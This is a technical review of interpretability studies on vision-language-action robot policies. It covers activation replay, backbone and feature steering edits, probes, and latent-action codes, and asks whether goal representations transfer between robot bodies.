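Like π0.7, π0.5 refines each action chunk from random noise ε in steps δ·v, so the finished chunk is ε plus the sum of these steps. The action expert computes each v from its last layer. If researchers overwrite that layer at every step, each v is the recorded one, whatever the cameras see, and the only thing that can still vary is the starting noise:

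a = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

When the injected run also reuses the recorded noise, the noise terms cancel and a = a_A, so the robot receives exactly the commands it received during the recording. Grant and colleagues confirmed this exact match in simulation. They reused the noise on the UR10e because without it the override was weak and the gripper commands were too large.

The injection therefore amounts to playing back a file of motor commands. The researchers had fixed those commands before they moved the toy, and nothing the network computed from the new images could change them. A policy's backbone could represent "toy in bowl" in a form that suits any scene and any robot, and its expert could work out the path from the camera images. Replaying that policy's last layer would still send the arm to the old coordinates in 50 of 50 trials.

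The simulated runs used fresh noise, which added the term ε_B − ε_A to their commands. In two checks, this term produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action with a total length of 1.03. It probably explains why, in the mixing experiment, the movements resembled task A most at m = 0.5 (an average cosine of 0.705) and less at m = 1 (0.551). At m = 0.5, half of the live activity remains, so the network can still remove some of the noise.

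The policy's behavior without injection is more informative about its goals. When the researchers gave the policy the ordinary instruction and moved the object, the UR10e arm reached for the object in its new place. Without injection, then, the policy was using its cameras to find its target, and Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program.

Separate evidence indicates that fine-tuned policies depend too much on position. In LIBERO-PRO's tests with displaced objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 failed from every layout in a series of 25 starting layouts, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. X-VLA also failed in that series, whereas OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of the same 25 layouts. On the UR10e, once a recording ended and the policy ran without it, the arm repeated fragments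 of its training tasks at their original positions.

These failures show that the policy has learned its training layouts too closely, but not that it represents coordinates instead of objects, since a robot can also fail by aiming at the right object and grasping it badly. Overwriting earlier layers of the action expert would help separate these explanations, because the later layers could still take in live information from the backbone. Researchers could then see at what depth the arm stops following a displaced object and starts going to the recorded place. Grant and colleagues injected activity into OpenVLA-OFT at several depths, from its first layer to its last, but the 96.4% figure for that model combines the results from all of them.

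### What the backbone contributes

So an abstract goal could exist upstream, but the replay gives no reason to think one does. The argument for one relies on experiments with instructions and the backbone. In the simplest of these, Grant and colleagues gave five models an empty instruction.

| Model | LIBERO-Object, correct instruction | LIBERO-Object, empty instruction | LIBERO-Goal, correct instruction | LIBERO-Goal, empty instruction |
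|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

Without a proper instruction, most models still succeeded at least some of the time on LIBERO-Object, where the scene makes the task clear, but their success rates fell sharply on LIBERO-Goal. SmolVLA, however, never succeeded on LIBERO-Object without a proper instruction. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reported that π0.5 succeeded 80.0% of the time on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction. The current version reports 5.8%, from 500 episodes, which suggests that language matters far more than the earlier result implied.

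A policy can depend on an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, slightly more often than when they asked for it normally. Changing the object's name also didn't significantly change where the gripper ended up, which is consistent with what Jiang and colleagues found when they swapped requests.

Probe results partly support the idea that the backbone holds the goal and the action expert holds the state of the robot and its surroundings. In π0.5, a probe identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert. In SmolVLA, probes recovered 58% of the linearly decodable information about the state from the expert's activations, but only 13% from the backbone's. The π0.5 result covers only the goal and the SmolVLA result only the state. The probe's accuracy in π0.5's expert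 also shows that the goal isn't confined to the backbone.

The two parts also fail differently. Overwriting the expert sends the arm decisively to the wrong place, while overwriting the backbone tends to leave it hesitating until time runs out. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose faults in robots. The difference is weak evidence about goals, because the expert is closer to the output. Replaying the expert's recorded activity reproduces the recorded movement almost directly, whereas the backbone's recorded activity has to pass through the expert, which also receives live information that may conflict with it.

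Removing layers is a less precise test. In GR00T N1.5, setting any one of the 16 action layers to zero reduced success to 0%, while zeroing layers that combine vision and language reduced success the least. *Drop-Then-Recovery*, a study that deletes whole blocks from VLAs, likewise finds that language backbones are highly redundant for robot tasks and that the vision and action pathways are more critical. The backbone could still represent the goal, because a robot may need only a few backbone layers to pick a task from a short instruction.

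### Restoring a goal without an instruction

The best evidence comes from an edit that supplies a goal missing from the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with function words filling the same number of positions. They recorded the backbone's activations in three runs with the true instruction and three with this filler, and calculated the average difference at every position. Then they ran the policy with the filler and edited a single layer or block of the backbone.

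The experiments used three kinds of edit. A patch replaces the activations at the instruction's positions with their averages under the true instruction. A positional edit adds the measured difference at each position. The third edit averages these differences into one direction and adds it at every position. The table shows each model's success at the chosen task with its most effective edit, which was the patch for π0.5 and SmolVLA and the positional edit for the others.

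| Input to the policy | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler and edit for the chosen task | 91% | 88% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler and random edit | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Filler and edit for another task | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit worked on four of the five architectures. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and processes images, words and actions in one stack of layers. The controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size would have worked.

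π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 did this on LIBERO-Goal, so the edit must have picked one task out of the ten that share a scene. SmolVLA's test used LIBERO-Object. In π0.5, even the single direction was enough for 113 successes in 150 attempts, and it worked on nine of the ten tasks. The same shortcut failed completely in SmolVLA, which needed a different change at each position.

Unlike the replay on the UR10e, this edit lets the action expert compute its own movement from live images. It therefore shows that activity in the backbone determines which task the robot performs, which replaying the last layers can't show. Grant and colleagues write, "The expert holds the coordinates and the VLM holds the goal."

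It is unclear how abstract the backbone's representation of the goal is. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of 18, after attempts at layers 9 and 13 had failed. That early in the network, the activations at the instruction's positions may still encode little more than the words themselves, in which case patching them would be much like changing the instruction's text. The single direction is somewhat better evidence of a representation of the task itself, because it is the same at every position and so can't encode a sentence word by word. But it could still be a blend of "bowl" and "plate" that the rest of the network processes as it would the words.

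Grant and colleagues also point out that each edit comes from successful runs in the same scene, so it restores something the policy already does there, and that they didn't test it against a competing instruction. A simple test would be to calculate the edit with the bowl in one place and apply it with the bowl 10 cm away. If the arm went to the bowl's new position, that would show the edit had supplied a target rather than a path. Also testing a paraphrase that doesn't mention the bowl would show whether the direction represents the outcome or the wording.

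### Bound to a place or bound to a body

A movement can be specific to a place but not to a body. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs seven numbers: changes in the gripper's position along three axes, changes in its rotation about three axes, and whether it should open or close. A conventional controller then works out how the joints should move. If someone sent the recorded commands to a different arm with the same command format and enough reach, its gripper would trace roughly the same path. Raibert's model of handwriting has different limbs share a trajectory in the same way.

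The experiments don't fully support even the phrase "absolute coordinates". Suppose the gripper starts 30 cm from the robot's base and the recorded changes in position add up to 20 cm. Replaying them takes it to 50 cm, where the toy was. If the gripper started at 35 cm, the same changes would take it to 55 cm, where there had never been a toy. Unless the starting position varies, replay can't distinguish a fixed place from a fixed path from the start. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* acknowledges a related limitation, that replay doesn't distinguish positions fixed in the workspace from positions relative to the scene.

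Replaying late layers would therefore be a misleading test of whether goals transfer between bodies, because the result would depend on the command format, which engineers choose. If the policy outputs commands for the gripper, a recording from one arm could make another arm perform the same task even if the policy had no shared representation of the goal. With commands for the joints, which π0.7 uses for folding laundry, the same replay would send a differently built arm to the wrong place, even if the backbone represented the goal identically for both arms.

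Grant and colleagues ran one model, X-VLA, on the Franka arm in LIBERO and on a WidowX arm and Google's robot in another simulator called SimplerEnv. Their SimplerEnv results provide little evidence about shared goals. The table of override rates lists 54.2% for the WidowX, but in a footnote in the earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, they say this is how often the robot completed task B despite the injection. They attribute it to overlap between the tasks.

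More relevant evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained on X-VLA's first layer in LIBERO. It accounted for 99% of the variance in LIBERO activations but only 34% in those from the WidowX. By the middle layers, reconstruction on the WidowX was no better than guessing the average. The activations for the two robots are therefore very different, but so are the scenes, cameras and tasks, and the robots could still share a code for goals. In Yang and colleagues' formula, g·u + b·w + g·b·v, the body b never changes for an autoencoder trained on one arm. It will therefore reconstruct the other arm's activations badly even if the interaction v is zero and the goal code transfers perfectly.

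The backbone edit suits this problem much better than replay. It subtracts activations recorded on the same arm in the same scene, so the constant part b·w cancels, leaving a difference along u + v. On a second arm, the change needed for the same goal lies along u − v. Researchers could calculate the edit on the Franka and apply it to X-VLA while the model controls a WidowX in a matching kitchen, with the objects moved. If the WidowX then reached for the right object in its new position, v would have to be small compared with u, and the goal that the edit installs would be largely independent of the arm.

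## Redirecting a robot by editing its representation of the requested object

Grant and colleagues' backbone edit supplied a task when the instruction was missing, in scenes where the policy already did that task. Overriding a conflicting instruction, with the objects in new places, is harder. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests this on MolmoAct2, an open-source VLA with a 36-layer backbone. The prompt asked for one object, and the researchers edited one to four features of the network's activity to make the robot pick up another.

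### Three ways to send an arm to the apple

A banana sits at the left end of a table and an apple at the right end. The prompt is "pick up the banana", so the first action chunk moves the gripper left. The researchers replaced activations at different points in the backbone with those from a run aimed at the apple. At three sites, this sent the gripper right.

At layer 3, the vector for the word "banana" encodes which object the policy should look for. At layer 7, the vectors for the external camera's view of the table encode where each object appears. At layer 23, a vector called the action-readout token encodes where the arm should go.

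All three edits have the same visible effect in this scene, so the researchers tested each one after a change that would reveal what it did. For the word edit, they swapped the positions of the apple and the banana. The gripper should now go left if the edit means "apple", but should reach for the banana on the right if it means "go right".

The image edit copies in activations from a mirrored scene, where the banana is on the right. The policy still targets the banana but locates it where the apple really is. If the prompt names the apple instead, the same edit should send the gripper left, to the real banana. The late edit adds one fixed vector, which should shift the reach to the other end of the table whatever object is there, so the researchers tested the vector on pairs of objects they hadn't used to find it.

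Only the word edit changes the policy's target. A single reach for the apple isn't enough to tell whether an edit changed the target, the target's apparent position or the gripper's destination.

### A block instead of a single direction

Replacing a whole vector changes everything it encodes, so the researchers looked for a few features they could edit to have the same effect on the robot. They compared the features of an SAE with those of a block-sparse featurizer, in which each feature can have several dimensions.

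An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each feature has one fixed direction d and one number z. The number can show how strongly a feature is present but nothing else about it. In the block version,

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

each z is a short list of numbers and each D holds as many directions. The researchers used three. The length of z, treated as an arrow in three dimensions, shows how strongly the feature is present, and where the arrow points shows which version of it is present.

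One block in MolmoAct2, for example, responds to the gripper. Its activity forms an X shape, and the position within the X depends on how far the gripper is open and which side of it the network is processing. The SAE represents the two sides with separate features and doesn't indicate that they are related. Another block represents fruit and vegetables, with related foods at different positions within it.

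The researchers trained both on the same set of about 52 million activations, from 45,344 episodes of robot data. Each activation could use about 21 blocks or 63 SAE features, which both amount to about 63 numbers. To build an edit, they added the features that differed most between the two requests until the edit had at least 75% of the effect of replacing the whole activations. Then they removed every unnecessary feature.

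They measured the effect at the end of the first predicted action chunk. If replacing the whole activations shifts that endpoint by p, and the edit shifts it by s, then the recovery is

R = (s · p) / |p|².

A recovery of 100% means that the edit moves the endpoint just as far in the same direction. Sideways movement doesn't reduce the recovery. The table gives averages over 52 comparisons involving 13 pairs of objects.

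| Edit | Changed for the test | Blocks needed | Recovery with blocks | SAE features needed | Recovery with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, layer 3 | Objects swapped | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image, layer 7 | Other object requested | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Position, layer 23 | Different objects | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The word edit kept most of its effect after the swap, so the edit can't simply encode "go right". Edits used fewer blocks than SAE features, but each block contains three numbers, so the word edit changed about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with the SAE. By the count of numbers changed, the SAE's edits are smaller at every site.

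The late edit's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the objects always lay at opposite ends of the table and changing one left-right feature would be enough to redirect the arm. Such a feature would work for any pair of objects because it doesn't represent the objects themselves. The test also doesn't show whether the edit could aim the arm at the middle of the table.

### Sixty attempts with the objects moved

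These tests covered only the first predicted movement. The researchers then let the robot complete the task, applying only the word edit. They prompted it with "pick up the [noun] and put it in the basket", although they had chosen the features with the shorter "pick up the [noun]". They kept the edit fixed throughout each attempt and randomised the positions of the objects and the basket every time. Each row below covers ten attempts with each kind of feature.

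| Requested object | Object the edit was for | SAE: went for it | SAE: put it in the basket | Blocks: went for it | Blocks: put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Banana | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Banana | Apple | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Cable | Bowl | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Bowl | Cable | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Towel | Mouse | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Mouse | Towel | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of 60 | | 53 (88.3%) | 45 (75.0%) | 60 (100%) | 56 (93.3%) |

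The researchers didn't repeat these trials with random features, but the design makes up for much of that. If an edit merely erased the noun, the policy would have to guess between two objects and would pick the intended one about half the time. The result of sixty out of sixty rules that out, and steering each pair in both directions rules out a fixed preference for one object. But guessing could easily produce the SAE's result of six out of ten for steering from towel to mouse.

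The blocks' advantage is harder to interpret because block edits used more numbers. An edit used 2.3 blocks on average, or about seven numbers, compared with 2.5 SAE features of one number each. Blocks may have done better because they match how the network represents objects, or because they copied over more of the new object's representation.

The edit changed the robot's goal rather than triggering a stored path. The same edit led to a different reach each time, and the robot ended up at the apple wherever it was. By contrast, when Grant and colleagues replayed recorded activity in the last layers of π0.5, the UR10e closed its gripper where the toy used to be. Layer 3 is early enough for the later layers to locate the apple in the live camera images.

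The edit changed only part of the goal. The destination still came from the words "put it in the basket", which the researchers didn't change. Only the robot moved the objects during each attempt, and nobody blocked its arm, so the trials don't show how flexibly it would have pursued the apple if something had gone wrong.

Like Grant and colleagues' backbone edit, this one may do little more than changing the object named in the prompt would. It works in MolmoAct2 because the policy acts on the object the prompt names. The fine-tuned policies that Jiang and colleagues tested usually didn't, so the same kind of edit would probably fail in them.

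Some evidence suggests that features this early represent more than words. In π0.5, a block at layer 3 responds both to words for containers and to containers in images from the external and wrist cameras. But the researchers didn't steer π0.5 with that block. If features taken from a picture of an apple could redirect a robot, the edit would have to represent the object in a form that doesn't depend on the word.

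The researchers also intervened on π0.5's training data. One block at layer 9 responds when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They fine-tuned the model again but ignored its errors on movements that overlapped with such moments, about 1.4% of the action data. When they then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained model took 12.93 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.13 seconds for the ordinary model and 4.34 seconds for a model retrained with random moments ignored. The retrained model still completed all 20 ordinary attempts, so the training weakened its persistence after failure but not its skill at the task. Such persistence is one of the clearest signs that a robot is pursuing an outcome.

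These results probably cover only one kind of body. The features come from DROID, a large dataset that many laboratories recorded using the same Franka arm set-up. The paper doesn't name the arm used in the steering trials, and it reports no comparison between robots.

### Changing the manner, the stage or the object

Earlier edits to VLAs mostly changed how a robot did its task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose output favours words related to a concept such as "slow" or "up", and fixed their activity at a chosen level. In simulation, fixing "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.73% further on average than fixing "slow" ones.

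Another experiment used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, fine-tuned to move toys with a UR5 arm. Editing the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, while editing random neurons had little effect. Editing the "slow" neurons shortened the predicted movements, but the robot carried out only the unedited predictions in that test. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons barely changed anything.

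Häon and colleagues used two models and two robots but chose the neurons separately for each, so their work didn't test transfer. They warn that the meaning of these directions can shift between models and tasks. Speed and height are also properties of a movement, so an edit for "slow" could work on every robot without showing that any two of them share a goal.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) edited features tied to the stage of the task instead. One feature in π0.5 is active when the gripper is lined up above an object. Turning it up made the simulated robot hover over the object without ever grasping it. Turning up a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, which was a plate in two tasks and a basket in the third. The same feature led to different places,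 so other activity in the model must supply the destination.

Such general features were rare. Swann and colleagues' classifier labelled 98.4% of the features at one backbone layer as memorised from particular training episodes when the model was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 94.9% when it was fine-tuned on the more varied DROID data. The exact shares depend on the classifier, which was trained on 30 hand-labelled features per dataset. Swann and colleagues also averaged the activations over all image and text positions before training their SAEs, which can blur the differences between nouns, whereas the MolmoAct2 study kept every position separate.

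The closest precedent for choosing an object comes from Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained a linear probe to predict from π0.5's activations which object the robot would pick up. If the probe's reading r falls short of the target value r*, their method adds

(r* − r) · W / |W|²

to every vector in the layer, where W is the probe's direction. This is the smallest uniform change that brings the reading up to the target, and it is zero if the reading is already high enough.

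On a real robot with the DROID set-up, the unedited policy chose a banana over a metal fork for a blender in 52% of attempts, and a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven in 48%. With the edit, it made these choices in all 50 attempts at each task. Changing the prompt instead led to the same choices in only 40% and 62% of attempts, respectively. The edit was less reliable for grasps, raising the share of attempts in which the robot held a coffee mug by its handle from 14% to 74%.

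Without the edit, the policy chose the objects equally often, which suggests that neither habit nor the instruction strongly favoured one of them. The edit therefore had less to overcome than in MolmoAct2, where it had to counter a direct request. Buurmeijer and colleagues also trained their probes on the policy's own attempts at the same tasks. Unless the objects changed places between attempts, a probe could do just as well by learning an object's position ("left") instead of its identity ("banana").

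Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, balanced the layouts to guard against this. They tested Häon and colleagues' method on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot, controlled by a π0.5 fine-tuned to approach red or yellow poker-style chips. The prompt was only "Approach the chips", and they amplified six directions associated with either red or yellow words. Over ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those for six random directions, whereas naming the colour in the prompt had a clear effect. But in Buurmeijer and colleagues' comparison, the same method led π0.5 to choose the glass bowl in 94% of attempts. Success with one pair of objects on one robot therefore does not reliably predict how the method will perform elsewhere.

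Jin and colleagues' SAE experiments also show why we can infer little about goals from an edit that stops a robot from completing its task. Turning off any of the top-ranked features in π0.5's action expert cut success from 96.4% to nearly zero at most of the layers they tried. Milder suppression of features chosen for one task reduced success by 24.0 percentage points on that task and 26.9 points on a different one. These features seem to be involved in reaching and grasping in general. In the backbone, turning off single features made almost no difference.

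### Carrying an edit to another robot

A search of recent preprints found no study that finds a goal edit on one robot and applies it unchanged to another. The closest work transfers edits between tasks. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) push the action expert's activity towards patterns typical of successful attempts. A correction fitted on one task can improve success on another if the two tasks fail in similar ways, but it doesn't give the robot a new target. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) reports that steering had no significant effect on LingBot-VA, including when edits were transferred between tasks. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes its method as completely independent of the body, but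 its experiments used a single Franka arm.

The missing experiment needs one policy that controls two quite different arms, such as a Franka and a UR5e, with the same weights. Both arms should reliably fetch whichever of three objects the prompt names, including objects they rarely fetched in training. Researchers would find the edit for "apple" using only the Franka, then apply it at the same layer, position and strength while the UR5e is asked for the banana. They would move the objects before every attempt and compare several conditions.

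| Edit applied to the UR5e | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the arm goes for the banana, as requested |
| Apple edit found on the UR5e | The best result to expect |
| Apple edit found on the Franka | Whether the edit carries over |
| Bowl edit found on the Franka | Whether edits install a particular object or merely cancel the request |
| Random edit of the same size | The effect of disturbing the network |
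| Apple edit computed from text alone, with no images or robot state | Whether the arms share anything beyond the word |

The last control matters most at the word site. Both arms use the same language model, so they could easily share its representation of the word "apple" without sharing any representation of an outcome. If an edit computed from text alone works as well as one computed from the Franka, the experiment gives no reason to think the arms share more than the word's representation. Repeating the experiment at a later layer, or with a prompt that describes the apple without naming it, would then be more informative.

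Researchers would also have to carry over the feature values from the first arm, not just the list of features. The same block of features could be active for fruit on both arms, but the values within it that represent apple and banana could differ between the arms. If researchers recorded new values for "apple" on the UR5e, the edit would work even if the representation of the object was entangled with the arm.

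Yang and colleagues' formula predicts what should happen to the saved edit. Putting the Franka's move, u + v, and the one the UR5e needs, u − v, into the recovery formula gives

(u + v) · (u − v) / |u − v|² = (|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²) = α.

The transferred edit therefore covers a fraction α of the required change. It has its full effect if the code is factorised (α = 1), no effect if α = 0, and the opposite effect if α = −1. The arm's choice of object need not change in proportion to α, since a network may switch abruptly from one target to another. Testing the edit at several strengths on both arms would show whether a failed transfer was too weak or in the wrong direction.

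Researchers should also check that a probe still identifies the body as the UR5e after the edit, and that the arm's grasps and speeds resemble those it uses when it is prompted for the apple without any edit.

Edits at the three sites in MolmoAct2 may well differ in how well they transfer between arms. The word edit seems the most likely to transfer, because it acts early and the rest of the network still computes the movement. The late edit could fail even if the policy represents an apple the same way for both arms. If the UR5e stands on the opposite side of the table, a vector that means "reach to the right" on the Franka could send the UR5e's gripper to the wrong end.

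## Reading the robot's identity from shared action codes

An edit can carry over from one arm to another only if the network represents something the same way for both. Some engineers try to build such a shared representation by training a network to describe the movements of many robots, and often of people, in a common code called a latent action. Several studies from 2026 checked how much information about the robot can still be read from this code.

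An action code that doesn't reveal which robot is acting doesn't necessarily represent the goal. Two robots can share a code for "move left" without sharing one for "clear the table". So it matters what the code describes, as well as whether the robot can be identified from it.

### Inferring an action from two pictures

A latent-action model learns from pairs of pictures taken a moment apart, o_t and o_{t+H}. It consists of two networks that train together. The inverse dynamics model f compares the two pictures and outputs a short list of numbers, z. The forward dynamics model g receives only the first picture and z, and has to predict the second:

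z = f(o_t, o_{t+H}), ô_{t+H} = g(o_t, z).

Training reduces the difference between the predicted picture and the real one. It doesn't require a record of the robot's commands, so it can also use videos of people.

Controlling a robot with the code takes three more steps, described in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026). First, the inverse model labels every moment of the demonstrations with its z. A policy then learns to predict these labels from the current picture and the instruction, since a running robot has no picture of the future. Finally, a small decoder for each robot learns to convert z into that robot's commands.

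We have good reason to hope that z will leave out the body. The first picture already shows the forward model which robot is moving, so z only needs to add what changed. Engineers also keep z small, which leaves little room to encode the gripper again.

But the training doesn't guarantee this. Let m be +1 for a leftward movement and −1 for a rightward one, and let b be +1 or −1 depending on the robot. The codes z = m and z = m·b are equally useful to the forward model, because it can infer b from the first picture and undo the multiplication. Both codes are also a single number, so keeping z small doesn't favour the body-independent code over the entangled one.

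Pictures also change for reasons unrelated to the action, such as a shaking camera. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear model and connects its training to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. The code can therefore capture a large irrelevant change and miss a small one caused by the robot. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) likewise shows that training to reconstruct the later picture causes the code to include irrelevant information from that picture. This may help explain why SALA's reconstruction-only code so rarely matched human clips to robot clips of the same task.

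### Two robots that swap tasks

Alvarez and colleagues tried to make the code less dependent on the robot. Their simulated demonstrations showed a two-armed Aloha robot clicking a bell, pressing a stapler and moving a playing card, and a pair of Franka arms clicking an alarm clock, turning a switch and moving a stapler pad. They trained one policy on all the demonstrations, then tested each robot on the other's tasks.

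The method compares movements in pairs. If a_i and a_j are the movements recorded at two moments, and z_i and z_j are their codes, training pushes cos(z_i, z_j) towards cos(a_i, a_j), so similar movements get similar codes. The model never has to output the movements themselves, a requirement that could tie the code to one robot's joints.

| What the policy learned to predict | Success on own tasks | Success on the other robot's tasks |
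|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Gripper movements | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Code learned from pictures only | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Code also trained to predict joint commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Code with similarity of joint movements, within each robot | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Code with similarity of gripper movements, within each robot | 70.3% | 53.0% |
| Code with similarity of gripper movements, within and between robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |

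The researchers then trained a small neural network to identify which robot a code came from, using 10,000 codes, half from each robot. Its accuracy was 100% for every version of the code they checked, compared with 50% for guessing.

This doesn't show that the codes describe the robot, because only one robot demonstrated each task. A classifier that recognises the movement for clicking a bell can infer that the Aloha made it. Alvarez and colleagues point this out, and they tested it by training the same kind of classifier on the gripper movements, expressed in the same way for both robots. That classifier identified the robot 77.9% of the time, so differences in movement and speed between tasks reveal a lot about which robot was used.

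The existing data could partly separate the two explanations. Researchers could train the classifier on one task per robot, such as the bell and the alarm clock, and test it on the stapler and the switch, where recognising the training tasks would not help. Recording both robots doing all six tasks would be better still. Other measures of leakage have a similar problem. *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* (2026) uses a probe that identifies which of four datasets a code came from, but the datasets differ in scenes and tasks as well as robots.

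Skills could still transfer even if the codes identify the robot, as with the factorised code (g, b). Alvarez and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the classifier's accuracy was the same for codes with very different rates of transfer.

### A new arm and no successes

Next, the researchers added a pair of UR5 arms that the latent-action model had never seen. They froze the model and the policy and trained only a new decoder, using 50 UR5 demonstrations of each task. The arms failed in all 300 attempts.

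The code itself seems to have worked at least roughly on the UR5. The researchers ran the frozen inverse model on recorded UR5 demonstrations, decoded the resulting codes and replayed the movements in the same scenes. The replayed movements clicked the bell in two of three attempts and the alarm clock in one of three, compared with three of three and two of three for the robots used in training. Turning the switch failed on every robot.

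The replay bypasses the policy, so the most likely source of the failure is the policy's choice of codes. The policy had learned to choose codes from pictures of an Aloha or a Franka, and a UR5 looks different. Alvarez and colleagues suspect this too, but their experiments don't rule out other causes. Adding wrist cameras to the latent-action model had cut transfer between the first two robots from 61.3% to 46.0%, perhaps because those views show so much of the gripper.

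This matters for goals because only the policy receives the instruction. The inverse model's input is just two images, so any representation of "click the bell" would have to be in the policy, which is the part that failed when the body changed. The swapped tasks are better evidence of a shared goal, because the policy used what it had learned about a task from one robot to control the other. But, as with π0.7's laundry folding, it may have transferred a way of moving rather than an outcome.

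### One human movement on eleven robot hands

Mohan, Huang and Potamias (2026), in *DexLatentWorld*, took recordings of people handling objects and used software to fit the same movements to eleven robot hands, three of which they kept out of training. Every hand therefore performs the same tasks, so recognising the task does not help identify the hand.

The model represents a scene as points in three dimensions instead of pictures, and describes each 0.2 seconds of movement with a code of 32 numbers. Training pulled together the codes for the same moment performed by two different hands, and pushed codes for other moments away.

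A linear probe identified the robot hand with 26.6% accuracy from the codes and 85.3% accuracy from the features that the model's encoder computes before producing a code. Random guessing among the eleven hands would give 9.1%, so the codes hide much of the hand's identity but not all of it.

The comparison exaggerates how much the code removes, because one probe received codes for five successive movements while the other received features of the first scene, which include the shape of the hand. A fairer comparison would apply the same probe to codes from a model trained without pairing the hands.

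A linear probe can also miss information that a code contains. For example, multiplying the two numbers in the code (m, m·b) gives b exactly, but no straight line separates the two robots. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time. The small neural network that Alvarez and colleagues used could learn the multiplication, so it is risky to compare their 100% with Mohan and colleagues' 26.6%, even apart from the differences in robots and tasks.

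Mohan and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from using one hand's codes to predict another hand's movement. They inferred the codes from the first hand's movement, gave them to the forward model with the second hand's starting position, and compared the predicted points with the second hand's version of the movement. The errors were broadly similar to those for codes from the same hand, even for the three unfamiliar hands. The codes also clearly control the prediction, since the average error for moving points on the hand was 7.9 mm with the correct codes and 75.0 mm with codes from unrelated recordings.

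This experiment redirected a movement across bodies, in a model that predicts rather than acts. Other tests also suggest that the code describes movement. Averaging a code for moving forward with one for moving right produced a path between the two, whereas an average of "fetch the cup" and "fetch the sponge" would have no obvious meaning.

The goal comes from outside the model. To control a robot, a planner predicts the results of 256 or more sequences of codes and chooses one using a scoring function that the researchers wrote. In some simulated tasks, this function measures how far an object is from its target, which doesn't depend on the body. For a real Sharpa hand, which wasn't in the training data, the goal was a pose of that particular hand, which the researchers recorded after moving the robot into it. The planner then searched for movements that would bring the hand to that pose.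 The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts, so the movement code was general enough for a new hand.

### Giving the network the wrong body

*CIALLO* (Choo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates information about the body from the rest of the code. It gives each robot a learned list of 128 numbers, the essential vector E. A shared decoder combines E with a movement code to produce that robot's commands. The paper calls the movement code "intent", but this code usually covers only half a second.

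Three encoders learn to produce this code from different information:

- The action encoder receives the recorded commands, the robot's joint or gripper readings and E.
- The vision encoder receives a current and a future picture, along with E.
- The text encoder receives the instruction and the current picture, but neither E nor the robot's readings.

The three encoders are trained to give the same moment similar codes, and the decoder is trained to recover the right commands from each code. To test what E does, the researchers replaced it with another robot's vector and changed nothing else. The table gives the average error in the decoded commands, which range from −1 to 1.

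| Code computed from | Correct E | Wrong E in encoder | Wrong E in decoder | Wrong E in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Two pictures | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| Instruction and current picture | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

Using the same wrong E to encode and decode commands didn't work. It should have worked if E were only an arbitrary key, so E must contain something about the robot itself. The decoder also depends heavily on E. Some of the error may come from combining one robot's list of joints with another robot's vector, which never happened in training.

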